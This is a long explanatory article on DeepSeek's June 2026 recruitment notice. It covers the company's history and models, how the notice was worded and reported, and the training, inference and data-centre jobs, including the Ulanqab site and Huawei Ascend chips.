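# DeepSeek's June 2026 plan to at least double every department

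## DeepSeek before the hiring campaign

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It develops large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. On 25 June 2026 it published a recruitment notice stating that "humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" and that the company was working to at least double the size of every department. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. In *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*, written for the Chinese news portal Ifeng, 姜 (2026) reported that this was DeepSeek's largest public recruitment drive since its founding. Until then outsiders had known DeepSeek as a company that stayed small, avoided publicity, took no investors' money and made little effort to sell anything.

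### A research company inside a hedge fund

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese business outlet Waves, describes two computers the fund owned. Firefly I cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Firefly II followed two years later. It cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and the others that 于 mentioned were large technology firms.

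Liang told 于 that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that he acquired the rest out of curiosity about the limits of AI. A business partner quoted in Fortune (2025) remembered Liang talking about a 10,000-chip cluster for training his own models, and had thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do that.

In April 2023, three years before the June notice, High-Flyer announced that it would set up an organisation for AGI research. It chose the name DeepSeek in May, and the organisation became a separate company in July. DeepSeek still describes itself on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as "dedicated to making AGI a reality".

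DeepSeek at first had no outside investors partly because investors were reluctant. In May 2023 Liang said he was talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists had doubts about a company that put research first, because they needed an exit and wanted products on sale soon. High-Flyer's research budget paid for the work instead. By July 2024 Liang no longer seemed to be looking. In a second Waves interview that month, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives in English translation, he said that DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans and that its problem had never been money, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips to China. He also kept control of the company, personally holding about 82 per cent of it when it took its first outside money in June 2026.

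### How R1 made the company famous

A language model is trained in two stages. The first and larger stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. Running the trained model to answer users' requests is called inference, and each request costs money. A developer that releases open weights publishes the numbers a model acquired in training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek and much of the press call this "open source", although DeepSeek does not release its training data.

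DeepSeek was first noticed in China for how little it charged for the use of its models. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, cost 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the saving came from a redesign of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it. The redesign cut the memory attention needed to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in the following weeks. Liang said that he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek's price was still slightly above its costs.

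Efficiency also mattered to him because he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and China could not freely buy the chips. Weaker model structure and training methods doubled the requirement, he thought, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

DeepSeek became internationally famous with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and said it performed on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, in mathematics, code and reasoning (DeepSeek, 2025). It credited large-scale reinforcement learning in post-training, with very little human-labelled data. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for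 o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and invited others to train their own models on R1's output.

A week later, on 27 January, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in Apple's US store, and share prices fell across the AI business. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Constellation Energy, an electricity supplier that had gained from the growth of data centres, also dropped 20 per cent (Fortune, 2025). If such a good model could be so cheap, the world might need fewer chips and less power than investors had assumed.

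DeepSeek was better equipped than its popular image as a tiny laboratory beating the giants on a shoestring suggests. The 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips it acknowledged were enough to put it among the best-equipped developers in China. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to far more, upwards of 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, according to ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview, written before R1's full release. R1's price is also a poor guide to what the research cost, since it shows only what customers paid.

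### How the small company worked

Liang described DeepSeek in 2024 as "entirely bottom-up". Researchers generally had no preassigned roles. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval and recruit interested colleagues, and management directed resources to an idea only after it had shown promise. The attention redesign behind V2, for example, began when a young researcher who had been summarising how attention mechanisms had developed thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making the idea work.

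Liang preferred to hire young people. The company recruited mainly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Liang told Yu in 2023 that experienced people say immediately how something should be done, while inexperienced people have to work it out again and may find a solution that fits the current situation better. High-Flyer set no numerical performance targets, and Liang gave new recruits important work and did not interfere. He liked to stress passion and curiosity, but the pay also helped. Fortune reported that it was comparable to ByteDance's.

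An unnamed person close to DeepSeek gave 姜 a similar account in June 2026, saying that the staff had never exceeded 200 and that more than half worked on algorithms. Over a hundred of them could share a single technical document and see what everyone else was doing. This spreads ideas efficiently, but a document that a hundred people can follow may be of little use to several hundred.

The most recent account comes from the minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which leaked in late July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when they began to circulate. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, company tasks should take up no more than half of an employee's working time, and employees choose their own research for the other half, as long as there is computing power to spare. They rarely work overtime. Liang presented this as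 a condition of good research and also as a result of doing few things, because a company that turns down most projects has less work to hand out.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Liang or people close to the company, and he had reason to make DeepSeek attractive to researchers and investors. The accounts do agree with one another over three years. But the company's structure seems to have changed. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no hierarchies and no separate departments. By June 2026 it had departments and planned to at least double each of them. At least one, Cui Tianyi's Harness team, which builds agent products, was only a few months old.

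DeepSeek gave commerce a low priority but never refused to earn money. Liang said in 2024 that other companies could build businesses on its models, and that if such an ecosystem developed, DeepSeek would not need to make applications itself, though it could if necessary. He thought keeping the models secret would give only temporary protection, since competitors would catch up anyway, and that a company's lasting advantage lay in a team that had learned how to innovate. Publishing the models also won the respect of the researchers he wanted to hire. According to the leaked minutes, in 2025 DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products but kept them going because the users would not leave.

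### V4, Huawei's chips and the Chinese competition

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of its next main model, V4, on 24 April 2026, again with open weights. It came in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion. V4 was still a preview when the June notice appeared, and the final versions followed on 31 July and 13 August.

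DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes how the company trained the models. It pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. For post-training, it first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained one general model to imitate all the specialists.

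The main advance was in handling long texts. V4 can take in a million tokens at once. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that the previous model, V3.2, needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for text it has already processed. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A long task produces a long record that the model has to keep processing. DeepSeek advertised V4 as working well inside Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode, three agent programs from other developers, and said its own staff already used V4 for coding.

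In its April announcement, DeepSeek described V4-Pro's performance as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models", but its technical report was more measured. DeepSeek found V4-Pro slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and took this to mean that it trailed the best models by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, though neither was Anthropic's newest model by then.

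With V4, DeepSeek also moved towards Chinese hardware. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek now prepared its model for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. The technical report describes part of this work, a program that lets chips exchange data and calculate at the same time. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, but the version it released publicly was for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. China's state broadcaster CGTN reported in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026) that Huawei had announced support for V4 across its whole range of Ascend supernodes, large groups of chips that work as one machine. The Next Web, drawing in part on Reuters and The Information, reported that DeepSeek had also worked with Cambricon, another Chinese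 chipmaker, and had given Nvidia and AMD no early access to the model.

These accounts are mostly about running V4. Training a large model on Huawei's chips is harder, and in the leaked minutes Liang was only cautiously optimistic about it.

In China, DeepSeek competed with two large internet groups, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes the Doubao assistant. It also competed with two other start-ups, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM. In 2024 Waves had counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and Liang expected two or three of the other six to survive. By the spring of 2026 the survivors had caught up with DeepSeek. In its own report, DeepSeek placed V4-Pro level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on public tests of agent work, so it had no clear lead in that field even among Chinese open-weight models.

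DeepSeek had hardly tried to win users, but its app still had 129 million monthly users in June 2026, the third most of any AI app in China after Doubao and Qwen, according to QuestMobile figures cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. That same month, DeepSeek completed its first funding round with outside investors and then published the hiring notice.

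## The notice of 25 June 2026 and how applicants are selected

DeepSeek published the notice at 9:35 pm on Thursday 25 June on its official account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and put the same text on its website. The notice was titled 寻找闪亮发光的你, roughly "Looking for you who shine". DeepSeek also posted the openings on several social-media platforms that evening, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026).

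The financial press reported the notice almost at once. By 9:50 pm the news service Wallstreetcn had published a news flash, *DeepSeek发布招聘广告* (2026), and its competitor TMTPost followed at 10:03 with *DeepSeek：计划将所有部门的规模扩大至少一倍* (2026). Both led with the sentence about doubling.

### What DeepSeek wrote

The text above the list of jobs is short. 范 (2026) quotes it most fully in *所有部门规模至少扩大一倍！DeepSeek发布“英雄帖”*, written for the Shanghai news site The Paper. The quotations begin with DeepSeek's hiring principle that new recruits take on the most important tasks straight away. DeepSeek adds that many of them have quickly become leading people in the industry. Next comes the sentence about the eve of AGI, with an invitation to "sit in the front row of this era" and watch a new epoch begin. 姜 remarked that such a line would be unsurprising in another AI company's advertising, but that DeepSeek had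 seldom used grand language about itself, usually relying on its papers and models instead.

The main part of the notice's next sentence reads "we are striving to at least double the size of all departments", as translated by Tam (2026) in the Bloomberg report *DeepSeek plans to double staff across all departments*. The opening words, "as technology evolves", are the closest DeepSeek came to giving a reason.

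The Chinese verb phrase is 正努力 ("is working to"), which describes an effort under way, so DeepSeek could fall well short without breaking a promise. Much of the coverage used firmer wording. TMTPost changed "working to" to "plans to" within half an hour, and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) made the same change. Tam kept the weaker verb in the text, though the headline says DeepSeek plans to double. The technology site Kuaikeji, in *DeepSeek全网招人* (2026), also wrote "plans to", but it weakened the claim by dropping "at least", which turned a minimum into a target. "Plan" is a reasonable short name for what DeepSeek announced, as long as nobody takes it for a commitment.

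DeepSeek also left out details a reader would need to check later whether every department had at least doubled. The notice gave no deadline, no starting figure and no number of hires for any position. DeepSeek does not disclose its headcount, according to a longer version of Tam's report, so nobody outside the company could work out the starting figure from the notice.

Setting the target by department makes the sentence even harder to interpret. If every department at least doubles, so does the company, which is presumably why Liu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, wrote of doubling the headcount. But departments differ in size, so a team of five can meet the target with five hires, while a research group of a hundred needs a hundred. Some departments were also already growing when the notice came out. Cui Tianyi had been advertising jobs in his Harness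 team on X since 22 May, so the team's target depends a good deal on whether its starting size is taken from March, May or the night of 25 June.

### Seven categories, and 33 positions or 27

Below the text DeepSeek listed its open positions in seven categories. 罗 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，包含算法、运维、职能部门等七大类*, reported their names for the Beijing News that night:

- full-stack development and algorithms (full-stack developers write both the part of a program that users see and the part that runs on servers)
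- core AI systems
- operations and maintenance
- product
- product managers and engineers for model data strategy
- deep-learning researchers
- corporate functions

The first category is the largest, with eight positions, and the Harness team is in it. Most of the others are technical too.

The last category drew less attention, but it is the best evidence that DeepSeek meant "all departments" literally. Kuaikeji found openings there in human resources, finance, legal affairs and administration, and for management trainees in what DeepSeek called its core AGI business. 罗 thought it notable that a company that had kept out of sight since becoming famous was now advertising for HR and administrative staff. A company with a few hundred employees or fewer can recruit through its researchers' acquaintances, but one that wants to double needs people to handle many more applications, contracts and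 salaries.

Reports disagree on the number of positions. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026), which the South China Morning Post published three hours after the notice, gives 33, as do Liu, of the business outlet Yicai, and 姜. The Wall Street Journal apparently counted 27. The Times of India repeated that number, and ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the Times of India report, *China’s DeepSeek whose low-cost AI model shocked tech industry plans to double* (2026), refers to "27 different types of technical and corporate roles".

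Neither side explained its method. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek listed some whole teams as single entries, so counting entries gives a different total from counting jobs. The Harness team, for example, is one entry in Wallstreetcn's flash, but Cui was recruiting for three jobs in it: researcher, engineer and product manager. The safer figure is 33, because three journalists who worked from the Chinese notice reported it, while the 27 comes at second or third hand.

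Either way, the number of positions is a poor guide to how many people DeepSeek wanted, because a position is a type of job and can have any number of vacancies. In its next big advertisement, in September, DeepSeek sought 150 engineers, and Yicai Global reported that all 150 openings fell into two categories.

The count is more useful for comparing one notice with another. DeepSeek posted 17 jobs in March 2026, many of them for work on agents, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). The June list was about twice as long and much broader. DeepSeek's recruitment had already been a trending topic in China in February 2025, two weeks after the release of R1, because of its scale and the salaries on offer, as 九派新闻 (2025) reported. 姜, a journalist, judges the June drive to be the largest since the company's founding, but DeepSeek made no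 such claim in the passages that reporters quoted.

### Places, internships and applications

The jobs are in Beijing and Hangzhou, but the team that plans and runs data centres also has jobs in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode and Liu's longer article in Chinese, which cites DeepSeek's website. 姜 places the Harness team in both Hangzhou and Beijing, while 范, relaying Cui, places all of its jobs in Beijing.

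Every position was open to interns, including those in corporate functions. Internships are a normal route to a job at DeepSeek. In early 2025 an intern there earned about 500 yuan a day, plus lunch and an 80-yuan dinner allowance, according to 九派新闻. An undergraduate who worked 20 days a month could make about 10,000 yuan. Students with a permanent job offer could receive the salary for that job while still interning.

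Candidates applied by emailing their name, the position they wanted and their contact details, or by scanning a QR code to submit a CV.

### "Never sought geniuses"

DeepSeek ended by returning to the notice's title. It wrote that it had "never sought geniuses" and was looking for anyone with something in them that shines.

Liang had said something similar before, telling an interviewer that there were no unfathomable prodigies among the young graduates and students he hired. 九派新闻 recalled the remark in February 2025 and found that the job advertisements of the time matched it. They required no work experience, and the main requirements were a capacity for new ideas and either good programming or a record of academic research. 姜 likewise reads the June wording as a sign that DeepSeek cares less about degrees and CVs than about whether a candidate is outstanding at something.

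That is a fair reading of the intention, but the modesty is easy to overrate. When a company hires from the best universities in a country of 1.4 billion people, university admissions have already done much of the selecting, so the company gives up little by not looking for geniuses within that group.

The other principle, to "let newcomers take on the most core and important tasks directly", has more consequences. 姜 points out that most large technology companies do the opposite, starting people on marginal work until they have proved themselves. DeepSeek had good reason for its approach, as the origin of V2's attention design shows. But it was then a small company, where newcomers were surrounded by people who knew the work. In a department that has just doubled, half the staff are new. If they all get core tasks at once, either newcomers will do much of the most important work or DeepSeek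 will have to count many more tasks as core.

The Chinese word 新人, which Xu translated as "newcomers" and AsiaOne as "new recruits", can mean people new to the profession or people new to the company. The difference became important in September, when DeepSeek's advertisement for 150 engineers focused on professionals with two to ten years in the industry. This was a change of policy within three months if 新人 means beginners, but not if it means new employees, since an engineer with ten years' experience could still be given a core task on the first day. The June notice fits both readings, but the company's earlier habits suggest that it meant beginners.

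### The position for cross-disciplinary talent

One position on the list seems to contradict the closing lines. DeepSeek called it "AI cross-disciplinary technical talent" (AI跨界技术人才) and addressed it to people with "extraordinary abilities who aspire to contribute to the creation and development of AGI", in Liu's translation. The Chinese wording is, if anything, stronger, because it describes someone with abilities beyond those of ordinary people, whom many readers would call a genius.

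The position is open to people of any professional background. DeepSeek said it would pass each CV to the research or engineering team that best suited the applicant's interests and abilities. According to Liu's Chinese article, the things DeepSeek said would count in an applicant's favour include not following the usual path, having taken some field to its limit, and having started a business.

The two statements can be reconciled, because in both DeepSeek plays down formal qualifications and asks for evidence of unusual strength in something. They differ in how much strength DeepSeek wants, and for most of the 33 positions a candidate also had to fit a described job. The cross-disciplinary position is for people who do not fit any of those descriptions. It is probably a small part of the campaign, because a company cannot plan to double a department with applicants whose skills it does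 not know in advance.

### A test and three interviews

Cui is the source for what happens after someone applies. On 21 June, four days before the notice, he posted that his new team had large ambitions and a heavy workload and was still very short of people. He wrote that he was interviewing every day and putting up "little ads" everywhere, a joking reference to the flyers people paste on walls and lampposts in Chinese cities.

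Cui also explained the selection procedure to applicants, according to 范. They usually take a written test, followed by three interviews, and Cui conducts the last interview himself for the Harness team. He said that the number of vacancies had increased but that the process was the same as in DeepSeek's other groups. The evidence for those other groups is therefore the word of one department head, who had joined in March. Since this is only the usual procedure, there may be exceptions. Cross-disciplinary applicants are likely ones, because they have to be matched with a team before anyone can examine them on its work.

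If the head of a department interviews every finalist, the department can hire no faster than that person can hold interviews. Cui was already holding them daily before the June notice brought in more applicants. DeepSeek could hand the final interview to others, but then recent hires would increasingly be the ones choosing new colleagues.

### The dispute over Chinese

The Harness team's recruitment poster had started an argument because it required "good Chinese communication skills" (良好的中文沟通能力), which some readers took to mean that DeepSeek did not hire foreigners. Cui replied that similar US companies need people who can work in English, and that DeepSeek likewise needs people who can work in Chinese. He added that DeepSeek had no rule against hiring foreigners. 姜 calls the hostile interpretation a misreading, but the article's quotation from Cui omits his statement that there was no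 such rule, which directly answers the charge.

Cui's comparison is fair, but a language requirement has very different effects in the two countries. Requiring a working language is ordinary, and a common language matters especially in a company whose staff follow one another's work through a shared document. Researchers worldwide learn English because the field publishes in it, so an American laboratory that requires English excludes few of them. Far fewer people who grew up outside China can discuss technical work in Chinese. A rule that doesn't mention nationality can therefore still produce an almost entirely Chinese staff.

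DeepSeek can still recruit from one large group abroad, the Chinese researchers and engineers who have studied or work in other countries. In the Global Times article *DeepSeek's AI hiring spree on LinkedIn draws widespread attention*, Zhang (2025) reported that the company had already advertised jobs on LinkedIn in the summer of 2025 to attract more people from outside China.

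## The research, training and data-centre jobs

The June notice advertised jobs in nearly every kind of specialised work a language model requires, from collecting raw text to producing its first answer to a user. 姜, who listed the titles, thought DeepSeek was using the core-systems jobs to build engineering capacity for a larger computing cluster. The titles show only where someone would mainly work. DeepSeek's researchers had no fixed roles two years earlier, so the boundaries between the jobs are probably loose.

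### From raw text to a trained model

Pre-training data engineers turn web pages, books, computer code and other material into the text a model learns from. They strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates and set the proportions of different languages and subjects. They also remove questions that will appear in later tests, because a model that has already seen the answers looks better than it is. V4-Pro's training text came to 33 trillion tokens, so engineers have to write programs to find the bad material and can check only samples by hand. A mistake may show up only after weeks of training, when correcting it means paying to repeat much of that training.

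Distributed-storage engineers then spread the text over many machines and build the software that delivers it to the chips. If storage is too slow, the chips, which are the most expensive equipment in the building, sit idle. The engineers also manage the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

A model like V4-Pro is far too large for one chip. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. The Ascend 950DT, the Huawei chip that DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy in large numbers, has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Storing the parameters alone would take 12 of these chips. Training needs several times as much memory because the system also keeps a record of recent corrections to every parameter. Developers use thousands of chips to finish training in a reasonable time. The supercomputing-cluster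 engineers connect the servers and make them work as one machine.

Training-framework engineers write the program that runs on this machine. They take the researchers' design and divide the model and the text among the chips. In each training step, the chips process their shares, exchange results, and all update their parameters before the next step begins. If the shares are uneven, thousands of chips wait for the slowest one.

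The engineers for operators, communication and compilers work at a lower level. An operator is a calculation that a model repeats constantly, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and a kernel is the program that performs it on a particular chip. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, because one keeps its data close to the processing units while the other repeatedly fetches it from slower memory. Communication engineers speed up the transfers between chips. A mixture-of-experts model needs many of these transfers, since the parts of the network that process a token may be on several different chips. Compiler engineers work on the software that translates code into a chip's own instructions. Even small gains in speed can save a lot of computing time. For example, software that runs 20 per cent faster would shorten a 60-day training run by ten days, freeing the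 whole cluster for other work.

### Why large clusters keep stopping

DeepSeek also advertised for engineers responsible for the performance and reliability of its computing clusters. A simple calculation shows why this work needs dedicated staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip, together with its share of the cabling, memory and power supply, breaks down on average once every 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. If breakdowns are independent, a cluster of N chips has one every 50,000/N hours on average.

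| Chips in the cluster | Average time between breakdowns |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 260 days |
| 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

The chips are equally good in every row. All of them have to finish a training step before any can start the next, so one breakdown normally stops the whole run, and the engineers have to restart it from the last checkpoint.

If the 10,000-chip cluster saves a checkpoint every hour and needs 15 minutes to isolate a fault and restart, an average breakdown wastes half an hour of work plus those 15 minutes, or 15 per cent of the five hours between breakdowns. With the same routine, the 100,000-chip cluster would make almost no progress, because it would usually break down before it reached the next checkpoint. To bring its losses back to 15 per cent, the engineers would have to save and recover ten times as fast, with a checkpoint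 every six minutes and a restart within 90 seconds. Storage would then become a problem again. At ten bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model the size of V4-Pro is 16 terabytes, and writing it in ten seconds requires storage that can handle 1.6 terabytes a second.

A dead chip is also one of the easier faults to deal with. Some chips slow down without stopping, and others occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which can spoil a run for hours before anyone notices. So if a company buys ten times as many chips without improving its engineering, it gets much less than ten times the useful computing. 姜 argues more generally that DeepSeek could buy computing power and build machine rooms, but would get no technical results from them without enough people.

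### Running the model for users

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. Inference-framework engineers write the software that turns this file into a service for many users at once. The model answers each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the user's whole input in parallel, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and most of the work is reading parameters and earlier results from memory. The framework has to group requests from different users to keep both the processing units and the memory busy. It also caches results so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. If the engineers do this badly, the model still works, but it is slow or costs more to run than customers will pay.

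Platform operations engineers keep the service available, install new versions and move traffic away from broken machines. Breakdowns do less damage to the service than to training because each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips. If one group fails, the other copies keep running.

### Deep-learning researchers and the Frontier position

DeepSeek's deep-learning researchers design the models that its engineers run. They work on model structure and training methods, and this kind of research produced V2's more efficient attention and V4's smaller memory needs. Without it, the engineers could make the software faster, but the model design would become outdated.

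The notice listed a job for a "Frontier" researcher to work on "continual learning, self-evolution and new paradigms". Jiang described this work as longer-term exploration, unlike the engineering jobs, which serve more immediate needs.

Continual learning means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its main training. Most of today's models do not, because their parameters stay fixed while people use them. They can use a new fact while it is in the text they are given, but lose it when that text is gone. Simply training a model further on new material tends to damage what it could do before, because the same parameters hold the old and the new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and try to limit it by mixing in old material, restricting which parameters may change, or giving the model a separate memory.

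Self-evolution is a looser term for systems that improve through their own activity. A model might write mathematical problems, attempt them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, or an agent might rewrite its own instructions and tools. This depends on checking the results reliably. A computer can often do so in mathematics and programming, but where it cannot, the system may train on its own mistakes. In its strongest sense, the term means AI doing the research that produces better AI.

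The vaguest phrase, "new paradigms", presumably means alternatives to the current method of pre-training followed by post-training. A researcher in this job could spend a year on an idea that fails, which few product teams would accept.

Two papers co-written by a DeepSeek researcher give a little evidence of what the company's people were doing in this area. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek Researcher Co‑authors Two New Papers on Autonomous AI Research*, they dealt with AI that does research on its own and with continual learning. One compared 17 systems and attributed their limits mainly to difficulty accumulating knowledge continuously, evaluating themselves reliably and expanding their architecture, rather than to the underlying models. The first two problems correspond closely to continual learning and self-evolution. But one employee's co-written papers may not reflect a company programme.

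### The data centre in Ulanqab

DeepSeek's data-centre team was hiring people to plan, build, test and run data centres. TechNode found that it wanted electrical and civil engineers, computer scientists, and specialists in heating and ventilation, automation and energy. The job descriptions covered air and liquid cooling, and sites ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. Liu quoted one about building the infrastructure that future AI agents would depend on for their existence. *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, reports that DeepSeek also wanted a procurement team to obtain chips and servers, and that this team also had a job in Ulanqab.

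Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing, is the northern hub of Eastern Data and Western Computing, a state programme that moves energy-hungry computing to thinly populated regions with plenty of electricity. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) explained in April that the cold climate also lowers the cost of cooling. Operators measure a site's energy efficiency with power usage effectiveness, the total electricity the site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. As an illustration, improving the ratio from 1.3 to 1.2 would save 100 megawatts at a site whose computers draw one gigawatt. The distance from Beijing hardly matters to users, because a signal makes the round trip through optical fibre in about four milliseconds, far less time than a model takes to begin its answer.

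DeepSeek was hiring for the site, but the site's eventual size is much less certain. Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek was planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab. Its sources said the company aimed to have part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* noted that DeepSeek had not announced the project and that its cost and suppliers were unclear.

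In September Bloomberg, again citing anonymous sources, added that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there. DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions and Huawei had no immediate comment, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the report. On 8 September Liu wrote that neither company had responded publicly. The job advertisements support part of the report but do not confirm an order for 160,000 chips. They name the city and mention gigawatt-scale sites, and The Strategist found that engineers would evaluate "domestic AI accelerators", which probably means chips from companies such as Huawei and Cambricon.

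An order for 160,000 chips would be very large. It would fill about 20 of Huawei's Atlas 950 supernodes, which can each link up to 8,192 Ascend chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, reports that a building Huawei plans at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, can hold 100,000 AI chips. Yet the order would provide only part of the Ulanqab site's eventual capacity (TechNode, 2026).

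Huawei may struggle to deliver the 950DT chips DeepSeek ordered. One of Bloomberg's sources said shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit production to hundreds of thousands in 2026, and Huawei has other customers. Filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. That would fit with the data centre opening in late 2027, although the reports about the chips and the opening both come from Bloomberg and may share sources.

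### What Huawei's chips demand of engineers

Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek would use the chips for inference. One said it had no current plans to train models on the 950DT, although Huawei had designed and promoted the chip for training and DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, however, reports that, according to two people, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. The accounts can both be true, since DeepSeek could aim to train on more domestic chips without yet planning to use the 950DT, but they don't establish how soon it could stop relying on Nvidia.

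Even inference is demanding on Huawei's Ascend chips, because most AI software is written for Nvidia hardware and its CUDA platform. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of the chips, describes the software that replaces CUDA. Huawei's CANN supplies the basic operators and translates programs for the chip, another library handles communication between chips, and an adapter connects all this to PyTorch, the usual toolkit for building models. The chip has separate units for multiplying matrices, for simpler calculations and for moving data, and a kernel has to keep all of them busy to run fast. Engineers therefore have to rewrite kernels made for Nvidia chips. They can use a ready-made version of vLLM, a popular inference program, but it has only some of the Nvidia version's functions, and the selection varies by release.

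Some of the work would be necessary with any chip, because DeepSeek's models have unusual structures. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Nvidia's own inference software did not work well with V4 and had to repair part of the software.

Huawei's 950 series is also harder to write software for because the chips vary. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants, with different numbers of processing cores and different amounts of memory and cache. Only a fraction of the chips and memory stacks produced meet the full specification, so Huawei grades both and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. A kernel that suits one variant may waste part of another, and software that distributes work over thousands of cards has to allow for differences in their performance.

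The chips also have to work in large groups. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao et al., 2025) describes how Huawei's cloud business runs models from DeepSeek and other companies on 384 older Ascend chips in 48 servers. The system runs a model's attention, feedforward and mixture-of-experts parts as separate units, so engineers can give each part the hardware it needs. However, data have to pass between the parts for every token, and any network delay slows the answer. An 8,192-chip supernode has more than twenty times as many chips as this system.

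DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Chinese chips before the June notice. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported that V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, supported Huawei's software from launch. For V4, DeepSeek and the chip designers spent months rewriting parts of the model's underlying code, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). Even so, DeepSeek warned at V4's release that service capacity would be limited until Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

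### The inference code DeepSeek released

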